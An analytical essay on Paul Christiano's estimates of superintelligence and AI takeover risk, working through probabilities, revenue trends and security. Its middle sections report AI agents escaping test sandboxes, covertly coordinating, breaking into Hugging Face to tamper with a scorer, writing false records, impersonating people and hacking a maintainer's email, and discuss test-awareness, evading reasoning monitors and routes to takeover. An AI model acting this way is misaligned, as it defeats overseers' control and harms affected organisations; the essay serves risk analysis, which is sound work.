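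This is a good answer to the claim that a data centre can never produce broad ability, but a less convincing reason to expect that ability within a year. Some of the experience an AI system would need to learn from comes slowly, since a negotiation may last for months and a drug trial for years. The system could shorten the wait by running many copies that share what they learn, but they would still have to start gaining that experience. Lee's examples also raise the possibility that AI research could become very fast while the resulting systems remained clumsy at a lot of ordinary work, in which case they would not be superintelligent in Christiano's sense.

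### Why is revenue growth slowing?

The podcast also discussed revenue. If AI progress has doubled, customers should find the models more useful and spend more on them, yet revenue growth appears to be slowing.

*Anthropic's growth just flattened (really)* (Blodget, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $4.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second and $16.8 billion in the third. Quarterly growth fell from 141% to 45%. Blodget estimates that monthly revenue barely grew between July and September, so the slowdown may be sharper than the quarterly totals show.

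Growth of 45% a quarter is still very fast, and would multiply revenue by 4.4 if it continued for a year. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculated that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold early in 2026. By comparison, Anthropic's third quarter looks like a return to the industry's usual rapid growth after an exceptional spring. If Blodget's monthly estimate is right, though, this comparison overstates Anthropic's growth.

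Revenue is also a late and indirect measure of research progress. METR's estimate includes models that Anthropic had not released, which earn nothing from customers. Mowshowitz notes that adding recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. A company may also use chips for its own research instead of serving customers, and competition can lower prices while the models improve. None of this would stop the feedback loop, which only requires AI to be useful to the people and systems doing AI research.

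The slowdown is better evidence against a broad reading of METR's finding. If models were improving twice as fast at every kind of work, many more businesses would probably be finding new uses for them. Flat monthly revenue is more consistent with progress concentrated in programming, mathematics and other work that a computer can check. The loop would still run, but it would be less likely to produce superintelligence, which must cover "almost everything", by next November.

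### The other two chances in three

Christiano's estimate implies a two-thirds chance that superintelligence will not exist within a year, even if nobody slows down. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, notes that Christiano took care on the podcast to stress that the timing is highly uncertain.

Christiano did not break down the other two-thirds. Some of it presumably covers futures in which full automation takes several years, as his September range allows, and some covers futures in which automation comes soon but the gains fade for lack of chips or good ideas. It also includes near misses, such as the loop running exactly as he fears but producing superintelligence in January 2028, too late to count as within the year.

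## About 10%: how a takeover within a year could come about

A company could in principle build superintelligence and keep control of it. Christiano doubts that today's methods are good enough. In September he wrote that if people build superintelligence "without more robust alignment", he expects them to lose control of it permanently. His route from very capable AI to a takeover has several steps, and he is surer of some than of others:

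| Step | How firmly Christiano holds it |
|---|---|
| Training for reward can lead AI agents to seek power and hide misconduct | He is confident that it can happen, but gives no figure for how often |
| Tests are less informative when a system recognises them | He states it as a fact about current systems |
| No current alignment method is reliable enough for superintelligence | In Patel's summary, no single approach has better than even odds |
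| Developers lose control at some point in a rapid intelligence explosion | "Quite likely" |
| Slowing down at that point is very costly, partly because of theft | He is "worried", and sees a "good chance" of leaks or theft |
| AI takes over within a year | "More like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" |

Most of these steps have no number, and he does not claim to have calculated the 10% from them.

### How training could favour power

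An agent that practises thousands of different tasks will find that more computing power, passwords, information and the cooperation of other agents help with nearly all of them. Breaking a rule can also help if the grader doesn't detect it. Training strengthens the habits of seeking these resources and breaking rules because they led to reward, even though nobody intended to reward them.

An agent could have all these habits and still stop seeking power when its task ended. It would cheat, possibly in harmful ways, but it would have no reason to fight its developers for control. The danger is much greater if training produces an agent that pursues reward, or something correlated with it, beyond its task, because that agent would have a reason to stop people from switching it off or retraining it. Nobody can yet reliably tell which kind of agent a training run has produced.

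In September, Christiano claimed only that training for reward "could motivate" agents to undermine human control. The Hugging Face attack was the most serious incident on the public record when he wrote.

### The Hugging Face incident

The company Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the ability to attack software of several of its models, which it had confined to isolated virtual computers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents escaped, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face's systems and some of OpenAI's own. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

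The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and agents stuck on those 198 caused most of the trouble. OpenAI had set up the test so that the agents would work separately, but they found a way to leave each other messages and began to share discoveries and divide up the work.

Three outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done and why. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings. About 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Within four hours they had found a way to cheat that gave them the answer to any task in the test.

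The agents carried on because they thought the automated scorer would reject an answer if it could detect that they had cheated. Their most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it or tamper with it. But OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how they had found the answer, so the attack did nothing to improve their scores.

Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that she had assumed the agents were trying to steal answers. She found, more worryingly, that they already had the answers and were working on the system used to judge them.

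Hugging Face caught the intruding agents without knowing whose they were. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the agents reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. It used AI to go through more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours, a job that would usually have taken people days. It had first tried leading commercial models, but their safety guardrails blocked the work because they could not tell defenders from attackers.

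OpenAI made the connection four days later. By its own account, it had missed earlier chances. An agent had left the first unauthorised message on 12 May, during training, and later that month one team noticed messages and disallowed internet access. The people who handled a related outage in early July did not know how much the agents were communicating. They repaired the affected system, which happened to wipe the message board, and restarted the tests, but the agents had a new board running by 8 July. When an alert led OpenAI to investigate on 19 July, the agents already had full administrator access to one of its research clusters.

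METR and Redwood took no payment, but their agreement with OpenAI covered only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. It excluded the extent of the break-in and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards. The public depends largely on OpenAI for information about these, and OpenAI has an obvious interest in how both are presented.

### What a contained failure can show

The incident supports the first step of Christiano's argument well. OpenAI found that attempts to probe forbidden parts of the system became more common during one of the research model's training runs, and training then reinforced them. Some agents also stopped working on their own tasks and collected access, information and credentials that might be useful to the group. Others ended their runs early so the rest could learn how the scorer reacted. OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication came from training in which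 it had allowed agents to work together.

The evidence about hiding misconduct is more mixed. More than 7% of the transcripts that METR and Redwood examined contained false records of what an agent had done. These were small experiments and easy to spot, and the investigators saw no agent succeed in rewriting the main record afterwards. The agents seldom seemed to be trying to deceive people, though Cotra thinks they easily could have if they had focused on human investigators instead of the scorer.

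That is conjecture, but agents in other incidents that year did deceive people. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes agents that created false human identities to manipulate people during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, and OpenAI agents that impersonated the administrator of a German-language wiki. Moody objects to the word "rogue" because he thinks it misleadingly treats software as a person. A reader of Cotra's post similarly argued that hiding information or influencing the evaluator may be useful to a system that is trying very hard to complete its task.

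Christiano's argument does not require malice, though the complaint about vocabulary is fair. An agent that takes control of a company's computers to raise its score is as hard to remove as one that does it out of ambition. The more important uncertainty is how long the agent would keep trying and what it would do once it had the score.

Some of the agents' behaviour was reassuring. Several read the message board, concluded that the activity was unethical and left. Agents also hindered each other. A takeover plot among thousands of copies would be hard to keep secret if some refused to take part, or wrecked it. But the agents did not always act on their scruples. One paused because it thought an action was unauthorised, then continued when another agent with no authority over it told it to go ahead.

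OpenAI's safeguards also make a large difference. It had run the tests without many of the protections that its customers' models have. In later experiments, the set-up used for ChatGPT cut the tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. That is a big improvement, but a company can run a great many agents. If one run in 20 had gone wrong before, one in 2,000 would go wrong afterwards, and a million runs would still produce 500 bad ones. (The starting rate is invented.)

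The protections also have to be active inside AI companies, where the most capable models are. An intelligence explosion would begin there, on models the public has not seen. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports a warning from researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning that companies have often not deployed safeguards internally. OpenAI now requires that the written reasoning of its more capable models be monitored whenever they use tools in training or tests.

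Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that security controls alone won't prevent incidents like July's as agents become more capable. Better isolation would certainly have helped in July, and many people drew the simpler lesson that OpenAI should have disconnected the test computers from the internet. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, take a position between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities. They note that the safety community sees these incidents largely as an alignment crisis and expects alignment to become harder as agents learn to reason covertly.

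The July incident is much weaker evidence about whether AI systems could win a struggle for control. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, separates four kinds of event. AI agents have already broken out of confinement and into other organisations' systems. The other two kinds, full escape and infiltration from inside, remain hypothetical, though Sourbut thinks they may be close. A fully escaped agent would have to survive its developers' attempts to shut it down. In July, people removed the agents within days of noticing them, and Hugging Face did so with publicly available AI models. Defenders would be much worse off if the attacker were far more capable than any model they had.

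The record is also biased, because the public hears only about failures that somebody noticed. This one went on for two months before OpenAI understood it, even though the agents made little effort to be discreet. A series of contained incidents therefore does not show that containment usually works.

### When a system knows it is being tested

Christiano warned in Toronto that systems already adjust to what they think an evaluator wants. If he is right, developers can't rely on tests to find out which systems are dangerous. In an extreme example, the July agents had read up on the test and built their strategy around a check that did not exist.

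A safety test tells a developer very little if a misaligned model can recognise the test and usually pass it. Suppose that a developer thinks a new model has a 50% chance of being misaligned, and that an aligned model always passes. If a misaligned model passes only one time in ten, a pass lowers the chance of misalignment to 9%. If the misaligned model recognises the test and passes nine times in ten, a pass lowers the chance only to 47%.

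A failed test would still be informative in both cases. Awareness weakens the evidence from a passed test more than the evidence from a failed one, so developers may end up with many reassuring results that provide very little evidence.

OpenAI has responded by having other AI systems read an agent's written reasoning as it works. It concluded that its current monitors would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This is encouraging, although OpenAI improved the monitoring during the investigation, when it knew what to look for. The agents were also easy to monitor because they wrote down what they were doing, often in excited language. A system that had learned to keep its plans out of its written reasoning would be harder to catch.

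### A plan that depends on the AI

In Patel's summary of Christiano's account, the current plan for alignment has two parts. For the next few generations of models, developers can build better graders, the systems that score an agent's work, and fix the flaws that let agents earn reward by cheating. After that, they hope AI systems will work out how to align superintelligence during the intelligence explosion.

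The first part could run out quickly. At the pace of the early 2020s, a few generations of models might last for years, but an intelligence explosion could get through them in months. The work would also become harder to grade. People can check whether a program runs, but they might not be able to tell whether a research plan from a much smarter system contains a trap.

Developers can use several approaches together, so success could be likely even if no single approach has better than even odds. If three methods each had a 40% chance of working, and their chances were independent, at least one would work 78% of the time. But they probably aren't independent. Methods that all rely on people or weaker AI systems to judge the results could all fail for the same reason, and then a third method would add very little to the first.

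Handing the problem to AI makes some sense, because AI systems that can speed up capabilities research can speed up alignment research too. But developers would be relying on systems whose own alignment was in doubt, and they would have only months to check the answers. According to Häggström, Christiano thinks things will probably end badly unless the AI systems come up with something clever that people haven't thought of. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, as saying in September that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

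In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a podcast episode from late November, Patel (2026) says the researchers Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo disagree in an important way about how much it matters that current AI systems mostly seem pretty nice. A more hopeful view is that if good behaviour carries over from one generation to the next, developers might reach superintelligence without a new theory of alignment. The July agents that refused to take part are some evidence for this, but the 700 that joined in are evidence that good behaviour in ordinary use can break down under pressure, and a takeover would require only one bad failure.

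### From a data centre to a government

Christiano's takeover scenario, as Häggström retells it, begins inside an AI company during an intelligence explosion. Misaligned agents gain effective control of the company and copy themselves to computers elsewhere. Billions of copies, each more capable than a person, take control of infrastructure that depends on the internet, then overthrow the US government. Häggström compares the scenario's start to the Hugging Face incident "on steroids".

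Cotra describes a slower version of the early steps. Agents set up a hidden operation inside the company and interfere with the systems that should detect it. Because the company doesn't know about the operation, it keeps giving the agents computing power and building better models, which they recruit. It hands over more and more of its work until the agents control how it develops AI. By then, governments and armed forces may depend on the same AI systems.

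She wrote in late August that agents would probably be capable of the first step, the hidden operation, within six months. She gave no date for the rest. In the comments on her post, one reader listed seven ways AI might take power, including advanced technology, mass persuasion, robots and weapons, and thought most of them would not be available within six months.

This is the weakest part of the case for a takeover within a year. Cotra's version requires governments to become dependent on AI, and governments rarely adopt anything quickly. The faster version requires AI systems capable enough to take over without that dependence. Those systems would still need electricity, cooling and spare parts, which people supply and can cut off. Under Christiano's definition, AI systems would not have taken over yet if people could still cut off their electricity.

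Christiano replies that human allies and public confusion would help the systems. A government would have to find out what was happening, agree on a response and perhaps shut down services that its own citizens relied on, while the systems kept working at full speed. He told his Toronto audience that AI could go from relatively moderate effects to "superhuman" in a few months, which would leave a government very little time to do this. His reply makes a government's defeat believable if superintelligence arrives early in the year. If it arrives in month 11, the systems would have to win in a few weeks, and a takeover in the following year would be more likely.

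### Why slowing down later might fail

Christiano thinks the risk is well above 10% if developers go full speed ahead. They could instead continue for now and slow down when the danger is clearer. He thinks there is a reasonable chance that within a year or two AI progress will look risky enough for developers to want to slow down, but he fears they won't be able to. Gibbs quotes him as saying that "we may already be in the regime where our brakes are not good enough."

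Theft is the main reason an attempt to stop might fail. If a US company stops development because its newest system is slipping out of control, a rival that has already stolen the system or the methods for building it can carry on. The US government must then choose between continuing something it believes is dangerous and watching another country do it. Christiano ranked this among the most likely routes to "an extremely bad situation". Patel's summary names China as the likely thief.

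A thief could take the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) or the methods the company used to train it. The methods may be harder to protect, because an employee can leave with an idea without copying anything. Christiano told Patel that improvements to algorithms spread loosely even in normal times.

He also described existing security as poor. According to Constantin, he said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently had enough access to the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic to extract most of their algorithmic work. In *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, Harjas (2026) describes one such case from July, when the security start-up Hacktron broke into OpenAI by taking over two employees' accounts, and concludes that a hostile state could easily steal the company's secrets. That conclusion is reasonable for code and methods, but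 the case is weaker evidence about the weights of a company's best model, which may be more closely guarded.

Christiano therefore wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms now and resume when they can protect the results. This applies to both pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text and other data, and reinforcement learning. He said fixing security would take at least months, and possibly six to 12. If the work had started on the day the podcast came out and taken 12 months, it would have ended in November 2027, the same deadline as his one-third estimate for superintelligence. If developers improved security and algorithms at the same time, valuable ideas might leak before the security was ready.

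In Toronto, a week before the podcast, he had asked for something broader, saying "we should probably slow down immediately" and explaining that this meant "not training GPT-7, not training bigger, smarter models". The podcast proposal on its own would allow some of that training, because a company could keep its algorithms fixed and still train a bigger model with more chips.

A pause also uses up some of the lead that better security is supposed to protect. If a company is eight months ahead of its nearest rival, a six-month pause would leave it two months ahead if the rival kept going. Without the pause, it would keep all eight months unless the rival stole its methods and caught up at once. Judged by expected lead alone, the pause is worthwhile if the chance of theft is above 75%. For a two-month pause, the threshold is 25%. These figures leave out the extra time for alignment research,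 a large part of the reason for pausing, and assume that the pause makes theft impossible, which it would not. But they show why two people who agree about the danger can disagree about the pause if one thinks theft is nearly certain and the other thinks it is only possible.

Another objection is that a pause could come too early. Patel chose the line "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake" to introduce the debate between Erdil and Kokotajlo. A pause that starts before most people see the danger might collapse, or make a second one harder to get. This is less of a risk for Christiano's proposal than for a general pause, because his sets a definite task to complete.

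Christiano admitted to Patel that few people share his view. He thought a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on it, but did not say where anyone at either company stood. OpenAI has paused training before. After the July incident it paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. Slashdot's *After Dozens of Incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, OpenAI Pauses Model Training* (2026) quotes an Associated Press report of a pause in September, announced hours after the company said it was reviewing several more incidents from the summer. Both pauses came after something had gone wrong, whereas Christiano is asking companies to stop before the theft he fears has happened, while their competitors are still working.

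## How the figures fit together

Christiano's one-year figures are consistent if he thinks that development has a fair chance of slowing down and that superintelligence arriving within the year would lead to a takeover about half the time. He gave no number for either probability, so any value is an assumption, though his other remarks limit the range.

### From one in three to 10%

In the simplest model, AI takes over within the year only if development does not slow and superintelligence arrives. Let q be the chance that development does not slow, and h the chance that AI takes over before the year ends, given that superintelligence has arrived in it. Christiano's one in three is the chance of superintelligence if development does not slow. Then:

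10% = q × 1/3 × h

So q × h must be 0.3, and many pairs of assumed values satisfy that:

| Assumed q | Assumed h | Takeover risk if development does not slow (h ÷ 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 10% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 20% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 33% |

Someone who held the views in the top row would be sure that nobody will slow development, but would expect alignment to keep people in charge for the rest of the year in 70% of cases where superintelligence arrived. Someone who held the views in the bottom row would expect superintelligence to take over by the deadline whenever it arrived, and the only protection would be a 70% chance that people slow development first. Both would put the overall probability of takeover at 10%.

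Christiano's next remark to Patel, that the risk is "significantly more than" 10% if developers go full speed ahead, rules out the top row. If full speed means not slowing, the full-speed risk is 10% divided by q. With q at 0.9, it would be 11%, which few people would call significantly more than 10%. If we also assume that "significantly more" means at least 15%, q is at most two-thirds and h is at least 0.45.

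The full-speed risk also can't exceed one-third in this model, because the model assumes AI can't take over without superintelligence and puts the chance of superintelligence at one-third. Futurism changed the timeframe of the coin-flip estimate to "the next year or so". That is incompatible with what Christiano said on the podcast that same day, unless AI can take over without superintelligence or the fastest path makes superintelligence much more likely than one in three.

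Christiano's view that developers would "quite likely" lose control during a rapid intelligence explosion suggests that h is fairly high. An AI takeover requires that developers lose control, so h can't be higher than the probability that they do. If "quite likely" means 70%, q must be at least 0.43 and the full-speed risk can't be above 23%. The third row of the table would then mean that a high share of losses of control, six out of seven, lead to a takeover before the year ends. The second row would mean that five out of seven do.

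There is less evidence about the value of q, but Christiano gave one reason to doubt that people will slow down in time. He told Patel that risk assessment and governance are probably not mature enough for people to notice when things start to go wrong and respond properly. Mowshowitz thinks developers probably won't slow down significantly, but he says this in his own summary and doesn't quote Christiano saying it. If Christiano agreed, q would be above 0.5 and h below 0.6.

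All of these values are rough because the inputs are. If "more like 10%" covers anything from 7% to 15%, and "maybe 1/3" anything from 25% to 40%, then q × h could be as low as 0.18 or as high as 0.6. The case against a q close to 1 doesn't depend on the exact numbers, because Christiano compared the two risks directly and called one significantly larger. They would be the same risk if he were sure that nobody would slow down.

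### Takeover without superintelligence

AI might be able to take over while it is still worse than people at many things. It already shows some of the skills that would help. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, recounts an example that Christiano gave in Toronto, from a test of Anthropic's Claude by the UK AI Security Institute. A Claude agent had posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, and the project's maintainer was blocking it. The agent created a second agent that posed as a user of the product and vouched for the request. It also broke into the maintainer's email.

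The example of the fooled maintainer makes it hard to insist that the risk is exactly zero without superintelligence, though fooling one person is far easier than defeating a government. If the risk is 3% in a year when development does not slow and superintelligence does not arrive, it adds two percentage points to the full-speed risk, because such years make up two-thirds of the no-slowdown cases. With q at 0.5, h then falls from 0.6 to 0.54, and the highest possible full-speed risk rises from 33% to 35%.

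If the chance of takeover without superintelligence were as high as 15%, such takeovers would account for the whole 10% even if nobody slowed down, and superintelligence would add nothing. Christiano's argument for the short-term danger depends on an intelligence explosion, so he presumably thinks the risk without one is small.

### Superintelligence in November, takeover in January

If superintelligence arrives in the last weeks of the year and takes three months to gain control, the event given a one-third probability happens, but the event given a 10% probability does not.

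How much this matters depends on when superintelligence is likely to arrive. If it is equally likely to arrive in any month and a takeover always takes three months, a quarter of arrivals come too late. Then h is at most 0.75, even if superintelligence always takes over eventually, and the full-speed risk is at most 25%.

Arrival late in the year is more realistic, because AI systems have to automate AI research first and the explosion that follows could take months. The table below assumes either that the chance of arrival is spread evenly over the year or that it rises steadily from zero at the start.

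| Assumed time from superintelligence to takeover | Highest full-speed risk, arrival equally likely all year | Highest full-speed risk, arrival more likely later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 33% |
| 1 month | 31% | 28% |
| 3 months | 25% | 19% |
| 6 months | 17% | 8% |

The bottom right figure is below 10%, so Christiano can't be making those assumptions. With a three-month delay and late arrival, "significantly more than 10%" must mean a figure between 10% and 19%, and q must be at least about 0.53. Mowshowitz points out that small differences in how fast progress accelerates can greatly change the date of such events, and here a shift of a few months is enough to move the takeover into the following year.

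Christiano must therefore think that a takeover could be quick, or that it could begin before superintelligence is complete. His remark about losing control "at some point during that process" suggests the takeover could begin earlier. In the scenario he described on the podcast, misaligned agents gain control of an AI company during the explosion, while the company is still building better models. The takeover might then be well under way before superintelligence exists.

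Under Christiano's definition, a takeover happens once no one can stop the systems, which in some scenarios would be before it was visible. This shortens the delay and makes the 10% easier to reach. On the day of the deadline, people might also be unsure whether the forecast had come true.

The timing of the risk also affects how to read his warning about "the next 6-12 months". If the 10% were spread evenly over the year, the risk in the first six months would be about 5%. If the risk rose as the right-hand column assumes, it would be only 2.5%.

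### Takeover despite a slowdown

The simple model treats a slowdown as complete protection, but Christiano thinks the three-year risk would stay "exceptionally high" even if governments braked.

The 10% is an average of the takeover risk within the year if development slows and the risk if it continues at full speed, weighted by how likely each course is. So if the full-speed risk is above 10%, the risk with a slowdown must be below 10%. For example, if the risk with a slowdown is 4% and the two courses are equally likely, the slow course contributes two percentage points and the fast one must contribute the other eight, which makes the full-speed risk 16%.

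| Assumptions, with q at 0.5 | h | Full-speed risk |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover requires both superintelligence and no slowdown | 0.60 | 20% |
| 3% risk without superintelligence | 0.54 | 20% |
| 4% risk despite a slowdown | 0.48 | 16% |
| Both of these risks | 0.42 | 16% |

Each added route to a takeover accounts for part of the total takeover probability, leaving less to come from superintelligence, so h falls. A lower h doesn't mean that superintelligence would be safer in the long run, because h counts only takeovers by the deadline. If a quarter of arrivals come too late for a takeover by then, an h of 0.42 corresponds to a 56% chance that superintelligence eventually takes over.

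"Slowing" could also mean different things that a single q doesn't distinguish. A company could slow down in month ten, after its systems had copied themselves elsewhere, or one company could slow down while its competitors kept going. Christiano wrote in September that developers could slow development on their own as necessary, but that reducing the risk to an acceptable level would require coordination within and between countries. On that view, a slowdown by one company would lower s less than a slowdown by all of them, and it's unclear whether the condition "if we do not slow" would still apply if only one company slowed.

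### Are the fast paths the same?

The analysis so far has treated "the current development trajectory, if we do not slow" and "full speed ahead" as the same condition. If they are different, two of the limits above no longer hold.

Take three courses that development might follow, with invented numbers for each:

| Course | Assumed chance of this course | Assumed takeover risk on it | Contribution |
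|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed without precautions | 20% | 25% | 5% |
| Current trajectory | 40% | 10% | 4% |
| Slowdown | 40% | 2.5% | 1% |
| Total | 100% | | 10% |

The full-speed risk here is significantly more than 10%, as Christiano said, while the risk on the current trajectory is exactly 10%. The total risk would also be about 10% without any slowdown if there were a 10% chance of full speed at 25% risk and a 90% chance of the current trajectory at about 8% risk. In that case, q could be 1 after all.

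The one-third limit would also no longer hold. If racing without precautions raised the chance of superintelligence within a year to 50%, and h were 0.7, the full-speed risk would be 35%.

The podcast remarks probably describe the same, or nearly the same, course of AI development, since Christiano made them one after the other and both describe what happens if nothing slows the developers down. The coin flip's "most rapid trajectory" is more likely to be a different course, since he contrasted it with what he thinks companies will really do. The limits on q and h come only from the podcast, so they are fairly reliable. Conclusions that combine the podcast figures with the coin flip are less reliable.

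### From one year to three

Risks over different periods are easier to compare as hazard rates. A hazard rate is the chance that something happens in a given year if it hasn't happened before. With a hazard rate of 10%, the chance of getting through three years without a takeover is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, so the three-year risk is about 27%. This is slightly less than 30% because a takeover can happen only once.

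Conversely, a 50% chance over three years equals a steady hazard rate of about 21% a year, since 0.79 cubed is roughly one half.

The coin flip therefore implies about twice as much risk per year as the 10%. The two estimates are consistent because the coin flip applies only to the fastest path, while the 10% allows for slower ones. The coin flip should instead be compared with the one-year risk at full speed, which Christiano described only as "significantly more than" 10%. His figures fit together neatly if he meant about 20%, which is also the simple model's result when q is 0.5.

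Other values are possible if the risk changes from year to year. The next table shows the hazard rate needed in the second and third years for the total to reach 50%, assuming the rate is the same in both years and the fastest path is the podcast's "full speed".

| Assumed first-year risk at full speed | Hazard rate needed in years two and three | Share of the three-year risk after year one |
|---|---|---|
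| 10% | 25% | 80% |
| 15% | 23% | 70% |
| 20% | 21% | 60% |
| 25% | 18% | 50% |
| 33% | 13% | 33% |

Christiano told his Toronto audience that "much of the risk is further out". He said this just after warning about the next six to 12 months, so he most likely meant the rest of the three years. The last row fits this poorly, since it puts two-thirds of the risk in the first year. If "much" means at least half, the first-year risk at full speed is 25% or less. Assuming also that "significantly more" means at least 15%, the range is 15% to 25%. In the simple model, q would then be between 0.4 and 0.67, and h between 0.45 and 0.75.

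A rising hazard rate seems natural if AI keeps improving, but every year without a takeover is also some evidence that the danger was smaller than people feared, which lowers the estimated risk. For example, a forecaster might think there is a 50% chance that current safety methods are good enough, in which case there is no risk, and a 50% chance that they aren't, in which case the hazard rate is 40% a year. The first-year risk is then 20%. If nothing happens, the forecaster becomes more confident in the methods, and the risk falls to 15% in the second year and 11% in the third. The three-year total is 39%, well below 50%.

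For Christiano's total to reach 50% from a first year of about 20%, growing danger has to offset this good news. His one-third estimate explains how it could. Even without a slowdown, superintelligence probably won't exist at the end of the first year, so surviving that year would often mean only that it hadn't arrived yet. If the chance of superintelligence stayed at one in three each year (an assumption, and perhaps a low one if progress keeps accelerating), it would reach 70% over three years. A 50% chance of takeover would then require superintelligence to take over in about 71% of the cases where it arrived. That is close to one plausible reading of "quite likely" and a little higher than the 60% in the one-year model, as expected when the AI systems have more time.

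### What "high" can mean

The coin flip and the 27% are both estimates for narrower questions than how likely a takeover is within three years, allowing for everything people might do to prevent it. Christiano called that overall risk "high" in his November statements but gave no percentage for it.

Christiano's estimate of the three-year risk can't be below 10%, his one-year figure, because the three years include the first. If at least half of the three-year risk comes after the first year, the minimum is 20%. If the risk stays at 10% a year, the three-year figure would be 27%. If the risk grows over time as it did in his September estimates, which were 4% for one year and 15% for three, the three-year figure would be around 35%.

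The upper end comes from his hope, which Wells reports, that the true risk is below 50% because governments will slow AI development. A figure of 50% or more would mean he thought that no one would try to slow it or that trying would achieve nothing.

If the risk is 50% on the fastest path and an assumed 20% otherwise, the overall figure depends on how likely the fastest path is. It is 35% if that path has an even chance and 26% if it has a one-in-five chance. Christiano might object that 20% is too low for a risk he would still call "exceptionally high", though the phrase fits a one-in-five chance of humans losing control over the future. His wording elsewhere supports this reading. On the podcast he called the short-term danger "pretty severe" and, when Patel asked for a number, said 10%. In September he called the risk "meaningful" when his estimate for the next year was 4%. He evidently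 uses such words for how much a risk should worry people, which depends on the stakes as well as the odds.

"High" can therefore describe a probability of 50% or less. It also refers to a successful takeover, whereas Gibbs wrote that Christiano was suggesting AI "may try to take over" within three years, which is more probable. If there were at most one attempt, with a one-in-three chance of success, a 30% risk of takeover would imply about a 90% chance of an attempt.

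Christiano may instead have used "further out" to mean beyond the three years. The minimum would then drop back to 10%, and more of the danger would fall in the 2030s. This reading fits the order of his sentences less well, but it would help explain what he said about how his listeners will die.

### Is an AI accident the likeliest cause of death?

Christiano gave no probability for his claim that an AI accident is the most likely cause of death for most of his Toronto audience, but official statistics show roughly how high the probability would have to be for the claim to be true.

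Let a be the chance that an AI accident kills a given listener, at any time in the rest of their life, and c the share of all other deaths that the largest other cause takes. AI is the most likely cause if a is greater than c × (1 − a), which is the same as:

a > c ÷ (1 + c)

If the largest other cause takes a fifth of the remaining deaths, a has to be above one in six. (At exactly one in six, the other five-sixths of deaths remain, and a fifth of those is also one-sixth.)

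In Canada, where Christiano was speaking, the threshold is higher. According to Statistics Canada, cancer accounted for 26.2% of deaths in 2024 and heart disease for 17.7%. To kill more of the audience than cancer does, AI would have to kill more than 21% of them. All other accidents, including falls, crashes, drownings and poisonings, accounted for 6.2% of Canadian deaths, so AI accidents would have to be over three times as deadly.

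Cancer is a large family of diseases. If each type counted separately, the comparison would be with heart disease, and the threshold would drop from 21% to 15%. But most people who say they are afraid of dying of cancer don't mean one particular type, so 21% is the fairer threshold.

A takeover might not kill everyone, which raises the takeover risk that the claim needs:

| Assumed share of people a takeover kills | Lifetime takeover risk needed if the rival cause takes 20% | Lifetime takeover risk needed if it takes 26.2% |
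|---|---|---|
| All | 17% | 21% |
| Three-quarters | 22% | 28% |
| Half | 33% | 42% |
| A quarter | 67% | 83% |

Christiano thinks it "reasonably likely" that many people would die in a takeover or soon afterwards. If that means a 60% chance, and "many" means 80% of people, a given person's chance of dying in a takeover is 48%. That is close to half, so the row for half is a sensible one to use. In that row, the lifetime takeover risk is about one in three under the rougher assumption and above 40% with the Canadian figures.

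None of Christiano's one-year figures comes near this. A 10% risk of takeover, with half of people killed, gives each listener a 5% chance of dying from it. The three-year figures come closer:

| Takeover risk | Chance of death if a takeover kills half | Enough to pass cancer's 21%? |
|---|---|---|
| 10% in one year | 5% | No |
| 27% in three years, at a steady 10% a year | 14% | No |
| 35% in three years, from the September pattern | 18% | No |
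| 50% in three years, on the fastest path | 25% | Yes |

Most of his listeners have decades left to live, so a takeover after the first three years could also kill them. At a steady 10% a year, the total risk of takeover passes 42% shortly after the fifth year. If the risk is 27% over the first three years, a further 20% risk over the rest of a listener's life would bring the total to about 42%. Someone who expects superintelligence within a few years, and doubts that anyone knows how to control it, could easily believe the later risk is that high. The 27% risk over three years would also be enough if a takeover killed 80% of people, because each listener would then have a 22% chance of dying.

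The claim is also easier to satisfy because an AI accident can kill people without a takeover. If misaligned AI had a 3% chance of killing a given listener before people shut it down, for instance through an epidemic, the takeover risk needed in the Canadian case would fall from 42% to about 36%. Medicine may also improve, perhaps because of AI, which would lower the share of deaths AI needs to cause. If no other cause accounted for more than 15% of the deaths not caused by AI, AI would need to cause only 13% of all deaths.

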